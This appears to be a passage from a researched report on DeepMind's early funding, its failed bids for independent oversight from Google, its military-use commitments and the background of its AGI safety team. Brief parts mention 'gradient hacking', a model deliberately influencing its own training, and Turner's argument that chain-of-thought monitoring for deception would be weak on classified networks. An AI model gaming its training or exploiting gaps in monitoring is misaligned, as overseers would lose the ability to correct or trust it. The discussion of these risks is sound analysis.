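The reviewer understood "too expensive" but thought it bizarre to call AI mainstream in 2012. Events that autumn make it less bizarre, because they could reasonably have led an investor who made his money by being early to decide that he was no longer early in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students showed that a neural network could recognise common objects far better than earlier programs, and then auctioned themselves. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind bid and quickly dropped out, Microsoft left later, and Google beat Baidu with a bid of $44 million.

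Thiel's behaviour in 2012 looks as if he had made a contrarian bet on DeepMind and saw that it was no longer contrarian. If he had backed the company because he thought it was the careful project, the arrival of richer rivals would have been a reason to give it more money. Price could instead explain his refusal, since a venture fund has to answer to its own investors.

### Tallinn, Musk and the rest

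Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is more likely to have invested because of AI risk. He had become alarmed about AI through Yudkowsky's writings. People often name him alongside Thiel as one of DeepMind's original funders, but when someone did so in an online discussion, Tallinn replied that he had taken no part in the first round. He said his investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. This is the most trustworthy testimony about DeepMind's early funding, because Tallinn was describing his own investment and correcting a claim that overstated his role.

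A 1% stake would have been worth about $6.5 million at the $650 million that Google later offered. It gave Tallinn no power to outvote anybody, so any effect he had on the company's attitude to safety must have come from persuasion, and he did act as an adviser. He has said that he invested in AI companies hoping to steer them towards safety, and in 2023 he said he thought he had failed.

Elon Musk also invested later. He met Hassabis in about 2012, at a conference organised by Founders Fund, and gave him a tour of his rocket company, SpaceX, in which the fund had also invested. Over lunch there, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk was speechless, according to Metz and colleagues, and soon invested so that he could be closer to the technology. Walter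 Isaacson, in his 2023 biography of Musk, gives the sum as $5 million. Musk said on television in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return.

In this story, the investor learns to worry about the danger from Hassabis. If the recollection is accurate, Hassabis was telling people about the danger by 2012, which is the clearest early sign of his own view. But the warning was also an excellent pitch to an investor who wanted to survive the end of the world, so we can't tell from it how much the danger troubled Hassabis. Metz and colleagues don't say which of the two men told them about the lunch.

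Other backers had no known interest in AI risk. They included Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, and Scott Banister, an entrepreneur from Thiel's PayPal circle.

DeepMind got its first funding through a conference run by the Singularity Institute, but the investor worried that AI would arrive too late. Among the known investors, only Tallinn clearly got his concern about AI from Yudkowsky, and he did not invest in the first round.

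### Was there other money?

Mallaby's claim that the founders had "no plan B" seems to come from the founders. Legg told Metz that they had needed someone crazy enough to fund an AGI company, rich enough not to worry about a few million, and contrarian enough to ignore the professors who would advise against it. Mallaby's remark that nobody else was crazy enough is close to this, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. Legg was also explaining why they chose Thiel, not reporting that everyone else had refused.

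Money was probably scarce. AI had disappointed investors for decades. Hassabis's previous company, Elixir, had promised a political simulation with hundreds of characters, delivered a pared-down version years late, and closed in 2005. Mallaby thinks London had little venture capital for anything so speculative. The Millicosm *Book Review* mocks him for this, pointing out that London is a global financial centre and saying he writes as if the founders were setting up in Kathmandu.

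If Metz's figure is right, other investors supplied the remaining £600,000 of the first round. Some of it may have come from Humayun Sheikh, a British entrepreneur who describes himself as a founding investor. These investors may have joined only because Founders Fund was leading, so their money doesn't prove that the founders could have done without Thiel.

A better comparison is Vicarious, a Californian company that also started in 2010 and also hoped to reach human-level AI by learning from the brain. By February 2011 it had money from Founders Fund, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo and the venture firm Felicis. So Founders Fund was not the only investor willing to back such a company. But the others were all in Silicon Valley, and Hassabis, a neuroscientist from London who had needed a conference to meet Thiel, might have found them just as hard to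 reach.

In August 2010, Thiel's money was probably the only funding within the founders' reach. Other funding would soon have become available, because after Hinton's auction investors and large companies were looking for exactly this kind of team. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started as much as two years later and had to compete with Google and Baidu for its first researchers. The company could have failed as a result, or much the same people could have built much the same thing inside a larger firm.

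### Thirty hours with Hassabis

Besides Hassabis, Mallaby interviewed Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis, as well as Hinton and the OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. The LessWrong *Book review* calls most of the book carefully researched, but points out that Mallaby wrote "Oxford's Future of Life Institute" when he meant the Future of Humanity Institute. The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that Tallinn helped to found. The error is small, but it matters to anyone using the book to work out who belonged to which group.

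The Millicosm reviewer complains that Mallaby is too sympathetic to Hassabis. Elixir's staff demonstrated their game on souped-up machines with several processors, and Google DeepMind, under Hassabis, was later caught embellishing demonstrations too. The reviewer wrote that Mallaby "refuses to make that connection". If that's fair, Mallaby may have been equally gentle with Hassabis's memories of the founding, which nobody else can check.

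Hassabis was also still running Google DeepMind when the book appeared in March 2026. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that he gave up the chief executive's job on 5 August. While he led Google's AI work, he had strong reason to remember himself as careful from the start, and some reason to distance himself from Thiel and the Singularity Institute.

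Mallaby's statement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" has some basis. Hassabis came to AGI through games and neuroscience, he disagreed with the brain emulators at the 2010 meetings, and if Hodson is right, he went there mainly to find an investor. But his co-founder Shane Legg had known that crowd for years, and Hassabis himself spoke at its conference, had a slot at the workshop that followed, and took his first large investment from its patron. Hodson's word "alibi" also understates the lecture's substance, since it set out a plan for AGI that Hassabis had been working towards since 2005.

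Hassabis also shared one of the crowd's main assumptions. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. Bostrom had introduced the term to mean a world with a single decision-making authority at the top. Hassabis instead imagined a single project that would gather elite scientists at a secluded research centre to work only on creating a safe superintelligence before anyone else did.

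Mallaby traces the picture of a single project to the Manhattan Project and to *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel in which a child prodigy trains on a space station to save humanity. Hassabis read it around the time of his doctorate and identified strongly with its hero. Neither source has anything to do with Yudkowsky, but they supply only the setting. The reason for wanting a single project depends on the belief that the first superintelligence will decide what happens to everyone, and that competing teams would cut corners to build it. People around the Singularity Institute had been arguing about this for years, including Legg, who in 2008 had favored making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible. Hassabis could have picked up the argument from Legg, his co-founder, without joining that group.

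## What DeepMind asked of Google and what it got, 2013 to 2026

Hassabis had imagined one secluded project with no rivals, but by 2013 the field had suddenly become crowded and his London start-up had hardly any income. Thiel had declined to invest more, and large companies could pay researchers salaries that DeepMind couldn't match. Hassabis has recalled Google co-founder Larry Page asking him why he should spend years building a company like Google when he could use what Page had already built.

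Selling DeepMind to Google would solve its money problem, but it would also give an advertising company control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Hassabis and Legg both thought the first AGI might determine what happened to everyone, so the founders tried to limit what Google could do with it, first in the terms of sale and then in talks that lasted until 2021.

### The sale

Google had two rivals for DeepMind. According to Isaacson's biography, Musk, who already owned shares in DeepMind, told Hassabis that Page shouldn't control the future of AI. He and Luke Nosek tried to put together a counter-offer, and at one point called Hassabis from a closet at a party in Los Angeles, but they didn't succeed.

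Facebook was a more serious bidder. Hassabis has described testing Mark Zuckerberg over dinner by bringing up other fashionable technologies, such as virtual reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was as keen on those as on AI, and Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg didn't see how much more AI mattered. Olson writes that Facebook offered more money than Google, but that Zuckerberg would not agree to an ethics board.

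Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and accepted two conditions. One was a board to oversee the technology. The other was a ban on military and intelligence uses of any technology "coming out of DeepMind", in Hassabis's words as quoted in Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026). Hodson's sources for the 1843 article described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that put any AGI DeepMind built under the ethics board's control.

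If Olson is right about the offers, the founders gave up money for these conditions, which is better evidence of their sincerity than anything they said later. But Google had other attractions. It owned more computers than almost anyone, Page had been interested in AGI for years, and Hinton already worked there.

Google also gave up very little by agreeing to the conditions in 2014. Most researchers thought AGI was decades away, if it was possible at all, and Google had almost no military business to lose. When it bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in December 2013, it said it would honour that company's existing military contracts but didn't plan to become a military contractor.

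### One meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board met in August 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters, with Musk as host. Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and the chairman Eric Schmidt came from Google, according to Metz and colleagues. The outsiders included Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded LinkedIn, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI and effective altruist who had started Giving What We Can.

The presentation that people remembered afterwards was Suleyman's "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI would spread disinformation and take people's jobs and that the public would blame Google, and said little about extinction. He thought the company should share its wealth through a universal basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

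The board never met again. In December 2015 Musk and Hoffman were among the announced backers of OpenAI, a new laboratory meant to stop Google from dominating AI. DeepMind had briefed two funders of a future competitor on its progress. The episode showed a practical difficulty with outside oversight of AGI. In 2015 the outsiders who cared enough to join such a board, and were rich or prominent enough to stand up to Page, were also the people most likely to start their own laboratory.

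### Project Mario

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. The others would include its ventures in self-driving cars and life sciences, each with its own chief executive. DeepMind's founders saw a chance for DeepMind to become another of these companies, with a board that could say no to Google. Mallaby recounts the talks that followed, which DeepMind code-named Project Mario.

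Google offered a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent members. Neither company could have won a vote without two of the independent members, so much would have depended on who chose them. The offer went well beyond the 2014 terms, which provided an ethics board for the day DeepMind built AGI. A 3-3-3 board could have overruled Google on ordinary decisions from its first meeting.

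Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in the restructuring, objected that AI was central to Google's products. He had a point, because Google's search engine didn't depend on self-driving cars, but DeepMind's methods were soon cutting the cost of cooling Google's data centres and producing the voice of its digital assistant. If DeepMind were separated from Google, three outsiders might decide whether Google could use technology it had paid to develop.

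For leverage, the founders planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. But Google already owned the company, including its code and patents, so the founders could only threaten to leave and take their researchers with them.

By 2018 the two companies had a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal, that would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. At $1.5 billion a year, the whole outside fund would have lasted three years and four months, and Hoffman's share eight months. The founders could afford independence only if Google paid for it. Even with an independent board, DeepMind would have been formally free but careful not to annoy Google, like a university with a single donor.

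Suleyman writes in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that the founders wanted a "global interest company" that would have trustees and a public mission and would license its technology to Google. They reasoned that a single corporation shouldn't control anything so powerful.

Google never signed the final version. In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the talks were over, and Olson broke the story in the Wall Street Journal on 21 May. She reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. Almost six years after the meeting at SpaceX, the founders still had Google's money and a good deal of scientific freedom, but Google kept control. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which would have made DeepMind much harder to separate from Google.

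### Trust instead of a board

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had at first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning it wouldn't depend on anyone's good intentions. This experience led him to put his energy into building "real trust" with Google's leaders instead, so that he would have a say when a safety question came up. The change surprised some of his employees, but he said a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

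DeepMind's ethics board broke up after one meeting. In 2019 Google announced a council of outside advisers on AI, then cancelled it about a week later when employees objected to one of its members. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but staff and investors refused to accept the decision and forced his return within five days.

The best criticism comes from Alex Turner, who was a safety researcher at Google DeepMind until June 2026. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he argues that a person involved in the company's decisions faces the same pressure as a board at the critical moment, but has worse incentives because that person owns shares in the company and is friends with other decision-makers. He also points out that Hassabis came to favour trust only after Pichai had refused him a board. That doesn't make Hassabis wrong, but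 it is hard to tell whether he changed his mind because of what he had learned or because he had come to accept the refusal.

This kind of trust also depends on the people involved. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, and a successor does not automatically inherit whatever understanding he had with Pichai.

Hassabis still supports some formal oversight. In 2026 he asked for a standards body for frontier AI within the US government, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), which compares the idea to FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. The two positions are compatible because a board at one company restricts only that company, while a national body would apply the same rules to its rivals too.

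### The promises about weapons

The ban on military use lasted longer than the ethics board. It did so partly because, in 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of AI Principles. By the end of that summer there were three separate commitments, and they did not cover the same ground:

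- The 2014 terms of sale, as Hassabis described them, ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.
- Google's AI Principles of June 2018 ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. They left Google free to do other work for armed forces, such as cybersecurity.
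- A pledge of July 2018, organised by the Future of Life Institute, committed its signatories to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and so did its three founders and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research.

The terms of sale were by far the strictest, but they applied only to technology "coming out of DeepMind". The scope of that phrase became less clear as the company's work went into Google's products and later into Gemini.

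The principles had some effect at first. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract and cited the principles as a reason. It also said it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it may not have been able to win anyway.

In May 2024 two hundred people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to give up its military contracts. That was about 5% of the staff, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* (2024). They also asked for an investigation into military customers' use of DeepMind's technology and a new body to govern it. These requests were a version of what the founders had failed to get. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* (2024) reported that Google had taken no decisive action three months later.

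On 4 February 2025 Google removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis announced the change himself, in a post written with James Manyika. They argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025).

He defended the decision in two interviews over the next three months. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said "We're the same people who we were yesterday" and added that the benefits of any project would have to "substantially outweigh the risks of harm". In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), the interviewer asked whether he had compromised on the terms of 2014 to build AGI. He said he didn't think so and that "nothing's changed about our principles".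 He said the company needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win.

Turner thinks that last claim is plainly false. He is right about the text, because Google had named two things it would not do and then deleted them. Hassabis can reply that he meant the underlying test of whether benefits outweigh harms. But a company that weighs each case has more freedom than one that has ruled some cases out, and the 2018 list had been valuable to employees because it took that freedom away.

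### The Pentagon agreement

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Intercept sued for the documents, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) shows that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four contracts provided for the company and the military to share information with each other.

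Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed the same companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its prohibitions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI signed and claimed that its contract protected the same limits.

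Google signed the deal in late April, and its public-sector unit called it an amendment to an existing contract, according to Deccan Herald's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). The amendment allows the Pentagon to use Google's models on classified networks, where the military plans missions and selects targets. The government has not released the text, so the public knows of it only through one unnamed source who spoke to The Information. Reuters summarised The Information's report in Business Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works* (2026).

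By that account, both parties agree that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If the report is accurate, the restrictions are a statement of intent that Google can't enforce without a veto. Google would also struggle to detect a breach, because the work takes place on networks it can't inspect.

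Google told Reuters that it still agreed with the consensus against using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight. It said that providing access to its commercial models on "industry-standard" terms was a responsible way to support national security. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but wanted to be free to do anything lawful.

### Turner's campaign

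In January 2026, after federal immigration agents had shot and killed two people, Turner at first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to their agencies. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, he turned to the military contract.

He reasoned that Google could replace a hundred research engineers but not one or two of its stars, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of Gemini. Within a day or two he collected signatures on a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. People often say that more than 250 Google DeepMind employees signed it. Turner gives that figure once, but elsewhere he writes of about 250 from "GDM / Research", which suggests that some signatories worked in Google's other research group. He has kept most of the petition's text private, though the New York Times reported on it at the time.

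In March Dean, Turner and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. According to the New York Times, the brief added to some officials' worry that Google might sign a contract and later back out, as it had over Maven. Meanwhile, by Turner's account, senior managers kept telling him that Google's leaders would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why they would accept one.

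Turner also took vacation days to write a 25-page counter-proposal. The chief scientist would appoint a review body of seven, two of them from Google's cloud business, to advise on government contracts. It could delay a contract by up to ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it, but they would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI employees. The body would have less power than the board DeepMind's founders had discussed in 2015, which could have outvoted Google.

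Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. They passed him to their juniors, who liked the proposal but told him a response would take months. The senior pair then stopped answering his messages. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to take their questions. On 27 April more than 600 Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Google signed the deal within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, whose title quotes Google DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 that night.

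He left on 9 June without another job. Turner thinks Dean probably didn't threaten to resign, because if he had, the contract would contain at least one binding restriction. This inference is shaky because Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his own proposal, and Google's leaders might have let Dean go to keep the contract. Dean had left Google by early August. Turner welcomed the news but acknowledged that nothing public connects the departure with the deal.

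Turner's account is one man's, and he is angry with several of the people in it. But he names dates and admits mistakes, including his decision to ask at first only for protections for Americans. He also gives Google credit for withdrawing from a drone contract after an ethics review, so the review can stop some projects. But under a contract for any lawful use, nobody would need to submit individual projects for review.

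The protests have continued with less force than in 2018. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that the open letter had about a thousand signatures by early May. Another interviewee said that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder for staff to organise. In May, two unions asked Google to recognise them as representing Google DeepMind's British employees. The company told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise and that it valued "constructive dialogue" with its employees.

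At least two other people have resigned over military work. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, gave notice in June and said management had lost its moral compass. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori quit Google DeepMind, where she had worked on routing power through electrical grids. She objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, and in a farewell letter she urged her colleagues to "stay human".

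### Whose demands they were

Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts Liguori with researchers at various companies who have quit because they fear AI will turn against humanity. The same contrast appears throughout the history of DeepMind's dealings with Google.

Of DeepMind's demands, the 2014 demand for control over AGI most clearly came from concern about existential risk. AGI didn't exist, so only somebody who expected it and feared what its owner might do with it would have bargained for control over it. The demand also fits what Legg had been writing since 2006.

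The ban on military use doesn't depend on that belief, since a drone that picks its own targets is dangerous without being superintelligent. Suleyman is the founder most associated with the cause, and in 2017 he and Musk led more than a hundred heads of technology companies in asking the United Nations to act on autonomous weapons. But Hassabis and Legg signed the 2018 pledge too, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised it, exists largely because its founders worried about existential risk. The two concerns had some of the same supporters, so Suleyman doesn't deserve all the credit. The basic income, and probably the public mission of the "global interest company", were more distinctly his.

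The founders' wish to run their own company is harder to separate from their other motives, because every safeguard they proposed would also have given them more freedom from Google. But if they had wanted only independence, they would have asked for money and a majority of the board seats. The proposed 3-3-3 board would have let outsiders overrule DeepMind as easily as they could overrule Google. The founders may have expected those outsiders to be their friends, though, and Hoffman, who had sat on the first board and pledged a billion dollars, was certainly one.

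Google's response to a demand depended more on what it would have to give up than on the motive behind the demand. It agreed to an AGI board when AGI seemed remote, and to a weapons ban when it had little military business. It withdrew or outgrew each commitment once keeping it would have meant sharing control of its main products or refusing the Pentagon. Project Maven is the partial exception, and the pressure in that case came from thousands of ordinary Google employees, few of whom had any connection with DeepMind's founders or with rationalists.

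People worried about existential risk did not do much better in 2026 when they acted from outside. Turner asked Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent scientists who had warned about the risk, to speak up for Anthropic before the Pentagon's deadline. By his account, Russell agreed but issued no statement, and Bengio's office declined.

Turner does see a link between the Pentagon agreement and the older fear. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of deception. Turner expects that nobody trained to do this will be reading the chain of thought on a classified network. A model with bad intentions would then be weakly supervised while advising powerful people. This argument about existential risk would have made sense to the people who negotiated the sale in 2014. Neither DeepMind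 nor Google has published the agreement they reached in that sale, so outsiders can't tell whether it would still give anyone but Google a say if Google DeepMind built AGI.

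## Where DeepMind's safety researchers came from

While Google was turning down DeepMind's requests for an independent board, it was paying for a growing group of safety researchers. DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, and many of the team's members have public records of earlier jobs, grants and writing. These records are better evidence of rationalist and EA influence than the stories about DeepMind's founding, because anyone can check them.

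### The team since 2016

Most of the earliest members were theorists of a kind Legg knew well. Laurent Orseau had taught at AgroParisTech and written about idealised agents like AIXI. Jan Leike had finished a thesis under Marcus Hutter, who had also supervised Legg, and Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's students, joined in 2018. Victoria Krakovna was the exception, having arrived in 2016 with a doctorate in statistics from Harvard.

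Geoffrey Irving then joined from OpenAI, and Leike left for OpenAI in early 2021. By 2022 two groups were hiring. The Alignment Team studied how to stop an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. Irving's Scalable Alignment Team worked on getting very capable systems to do what people want even when people have trouble judging the result. The two later grew into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT).

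In August 2024 the team said it had between 30 and 50 members, depending on who was counted. That range excludes people at Google DeepMind who work on the safety of current products. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Those rates imply that it had 16 to 26 members at the start of 2023 and nearly doubled in about twenty months. Almost half of its members in August 2024 had therefore joined after the release of ChatGPT, or more if anyone had left in the meantime.

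In early 2025 Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led ASAT, with Legg as executive sponsor. One half of the team, AGI Alignment, worked on methods such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The other half, Frontier Safety, developed and implemented the Frontier Safety Framework.

By December 2025 Dragan, who had started as head of safety, was co-leading Gemini's post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model already trained on a large amount of text. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he reported to her and that his team's role was advisory. If he thinks something is wrong with a model, he tells Dragan, and if she agrees, she can recommend against launching it. Pichai can overrule them both. Dragan's new job gave the safety team a manager with a lot of influence over the product, but it also gave her responsibilities besides safety.

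Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe ASAT simply as the team led by Shah. The other leaders from 2025 may not have left, since the team's boundaries have changed. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, explain that ASAT used to do much of the Frontier Safety work, which is now spread across a huge number of teams at Google. Neither post gives a headcount, so the range from August 2024 is still the latest public figure for the team. A new figure would depend even more on whom the team chose to count. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an outside survey of the field, lists seven safety groups at the company, including people who ban abusive accounts and people who study the theory of agents.

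In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving about 90 people from DeepMind to the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. They were the responsibility team, which is separate from Shah's group, although the headline calls them a safety team. The figure is therefore not the size of ASAT, which is smaller. Some employees feared that the move would make the responsibility team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

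The division's leadership changed in the same month. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, would become the division's senior vice president. Legg was still at the company in September, but it is unclear from the public posts whether he is still ASAT's executive sponsor.

### Twelve careers and two rules

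The table below covers twelve people, some early and some recent, who have led or worked on AGI safety at DeepMind. The tally is this report's own, based on public records and people's accounts of their own careers. The strict rule counts anyone who had worked for or received a grant from a rationalist or EA-linked organisation before joining DeepMind. FHI and the Future of Life Institute qualify because both shared staff and donors with the movement. The broad rule also counts training programmes, fellowships and regular writing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, its offshoot for technical work.

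| Person | Relevant career | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurent Orseau | Taught at AgroParisTech; theory of ideal agents | No | No |
| Victoria Krakovna | Harvard doctorate; co-founded the Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes |
| Jan Leike | Doctorate under Hutter; six months at FHI | Yes | Yes |
| Tom Everitt | Doctorate under Hutter; Alignment Forum posts after joining | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Irving | Film graphics, Google Brain, OpenAI | No | No |
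| Rohin Shah | Berkeley doctorate; wrote the *Alignment Newsletter* | No | Yes |
| Allan Dafoe | Political scientist at Yale; ran FHI's centre on AI governance | Yes | Yes |
| Seb Farquhar | Ran a project at the Centre for Effective Altruism; Oxford doctorate | Yes | Yes |
| Neel Nanda | Internship at FHI; Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Alex Turner | Oregon State doctorate; grant from an EA fund | Yes | Yes |
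| Anca Dragan | Berkeley robotics professor; grant from Open Philanthropy | Yes | Yes |
| Dave Orr | Long career at Google, including language research | No | No |

Seven of the twelve (58%) meet the strict rule and nine (75%) meet the broad one. A "no" means only that the public record shows no such link. Someone may have had a small grant years ago that nobody wrote about.

Small changes in the rules change the totals considerably. Without grants and internships, the strict count falls to four: Krakovna, Leike, Dafoe and Farquhar. Counting a few forum posts as a link adds Irving and Orr and raises the broad count to eleven. The remaining person, Orseau, wrote a paper with Stuart Armstrong of FHI in 2016, so counting co-authors too would include all twelve. Between a third and all of these people therefore have a link to rationalists or effective altruists, depending on the definition, and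 any single percentage should be given with the rule used to calculate it.

The strict rule is reasonable, but it sorts Dragan and Shah badly. Dragan meets it because in 2017 she and a colleague at Berkeley received about $1.45 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder associated with effective altruism. By then she was already a professor studying how robots can work out what people want. Shah doesn't meet the rule, although he spent years summarising the field's research in a newsletter that much of the Alignment Forum read. Most people who know the field would put him closer to the rationalist community than Dragan is.

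Whether Shah meets the strict rule depends on whether the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group where he did his doctorate, counts as an EA-linked body. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016 with $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. If that funding makes it EA-linked, Shah qualifies and the count is eight. But Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so by the same reasoning Irving would count because he worked there. Few people would call OpenAI an EA organisation, so funding alone can't settle the matter.

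Legg isn't in the table. He received a prize from the Singularity Institute, and if that counts as a grant, he would be included under the strict rule too.

Everitt meets the broad rule because of articles he posted on the Alignment Forum after he joined DeepMind, so those articles can't show where he came from. He may have posted there only because an alignment researcher who wanted informed readers had to, whatever he thought of the community that ran the site. Without him, the broad count is eight.

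The sample isn't random either. All twelve people have some public profile, and one of the easiest ways to get one in AI safety is to write on the forums that count under the broad rule. Engineers who build monitoring tools inside Google are less visible. Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the team's main technical plan, had been an assistant professor of computer vision, according to *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. A list with more people like Albanie could well produce lower totals. Twelve people are also too few to establish the share for a team of 30 to 50, particularly since Leike and Irving had left by 2024.

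### How the team recruits

ASAT advertises where rationalists and effective altruists will see it. DeepMind announced openings on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. In early 2025 ASAT posted a long advertisement on the Alignment Forum and a separate one for a new group that would apply interpretability to Google's products. The July 2026 notice by Farquhar and Shah appeared in the team's newsletter and on the Alignment Forum. They write that anyone who found the post probably already knows how safety work inside an AI company differs from safety work elsewhere, which is a reasonable assumption about forum readers but not about software engineers in general.

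People can also apply through an ordinary job advertisement. The same month, a job board run by AnitaB.org, an organisation for women in computing, carried Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). Applicants need at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, three years in software or machine learning, and some experience of working with research teams. Google lists safety research only as a preference, so a good engineer who had never heard of LessWrong could apply.

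Such a person would still have to pass the screening. Applicants send a CV and a short note on why they want the job, then have a brief interview. The few who get further have about four longer interviews and a last round to match them with teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. Candidates may use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most of those who don't to fail.

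The first quality on their list is "mission alignment". They say that ASAT's members accept that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. The team doesn't require anyone to be an effective altruist or to have read the literature. In 2025 it told applicants that it didn't expect them to have read hundreds of blog posts on alignment. But its sample interview question was about "gradient hacking", an Alignment Forum term for a model deliberately influencing its own training, though applicants could ask what the term meant.

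This criterion probably favours people from these circles without anyone intending it. Farquhar and Shah say they find it hard to judge an applicant's commitment from a CV, and they urge people with no relevant experience to explain why they want to switch. Someone with a grant from an EA fund already has evidence of commitment on their CV. An equally committed applicant who spent five years on search advertising has to make the case in a paragraph, and could easily get a different result.

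Mentoring is another way into the team. By early 2025 about ten of its members were supervising outside researchers, many of them through MATS, a training programme that grew out of a Stanford student initiative on existential risk. Over the previous year they had supervised about 50 people, who produced about 25 papers. Shah and Farquhar count over 70 pieces of outside work in the two years to July 2026. Mentoring lets the team watch a possible recruit work for months, and it must learn far more that way than from an interview. Some former mentees now work at Google DeepMind, but many others are at Anthropic, OpenAI or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

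The team's hiring needs have also changed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah said the team now needed more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. The work involves more software engineering because any safety feature in Gemini has to work without disrupting dozens of other things. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, notes that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time. If the shift continues, a background in alignment theory should matter less for new recruits than it did for the people in the table.

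Some outsiders suspect AI companies of funding safety teams partly to attract EA recruits. Shah has replied that this doesn't fit DeepMind's history, since its founders were interested in AGI safety before there were any EA recruits to attract. He is right about 2010, but this doesn't explain why the company let the team nearly double in 2023 and 2024, when a safety team had become a real advantage in competing for talent. By then, the company could have been motivated both by concern about safety and by a wish to attract recruits.

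### Who filled the pool

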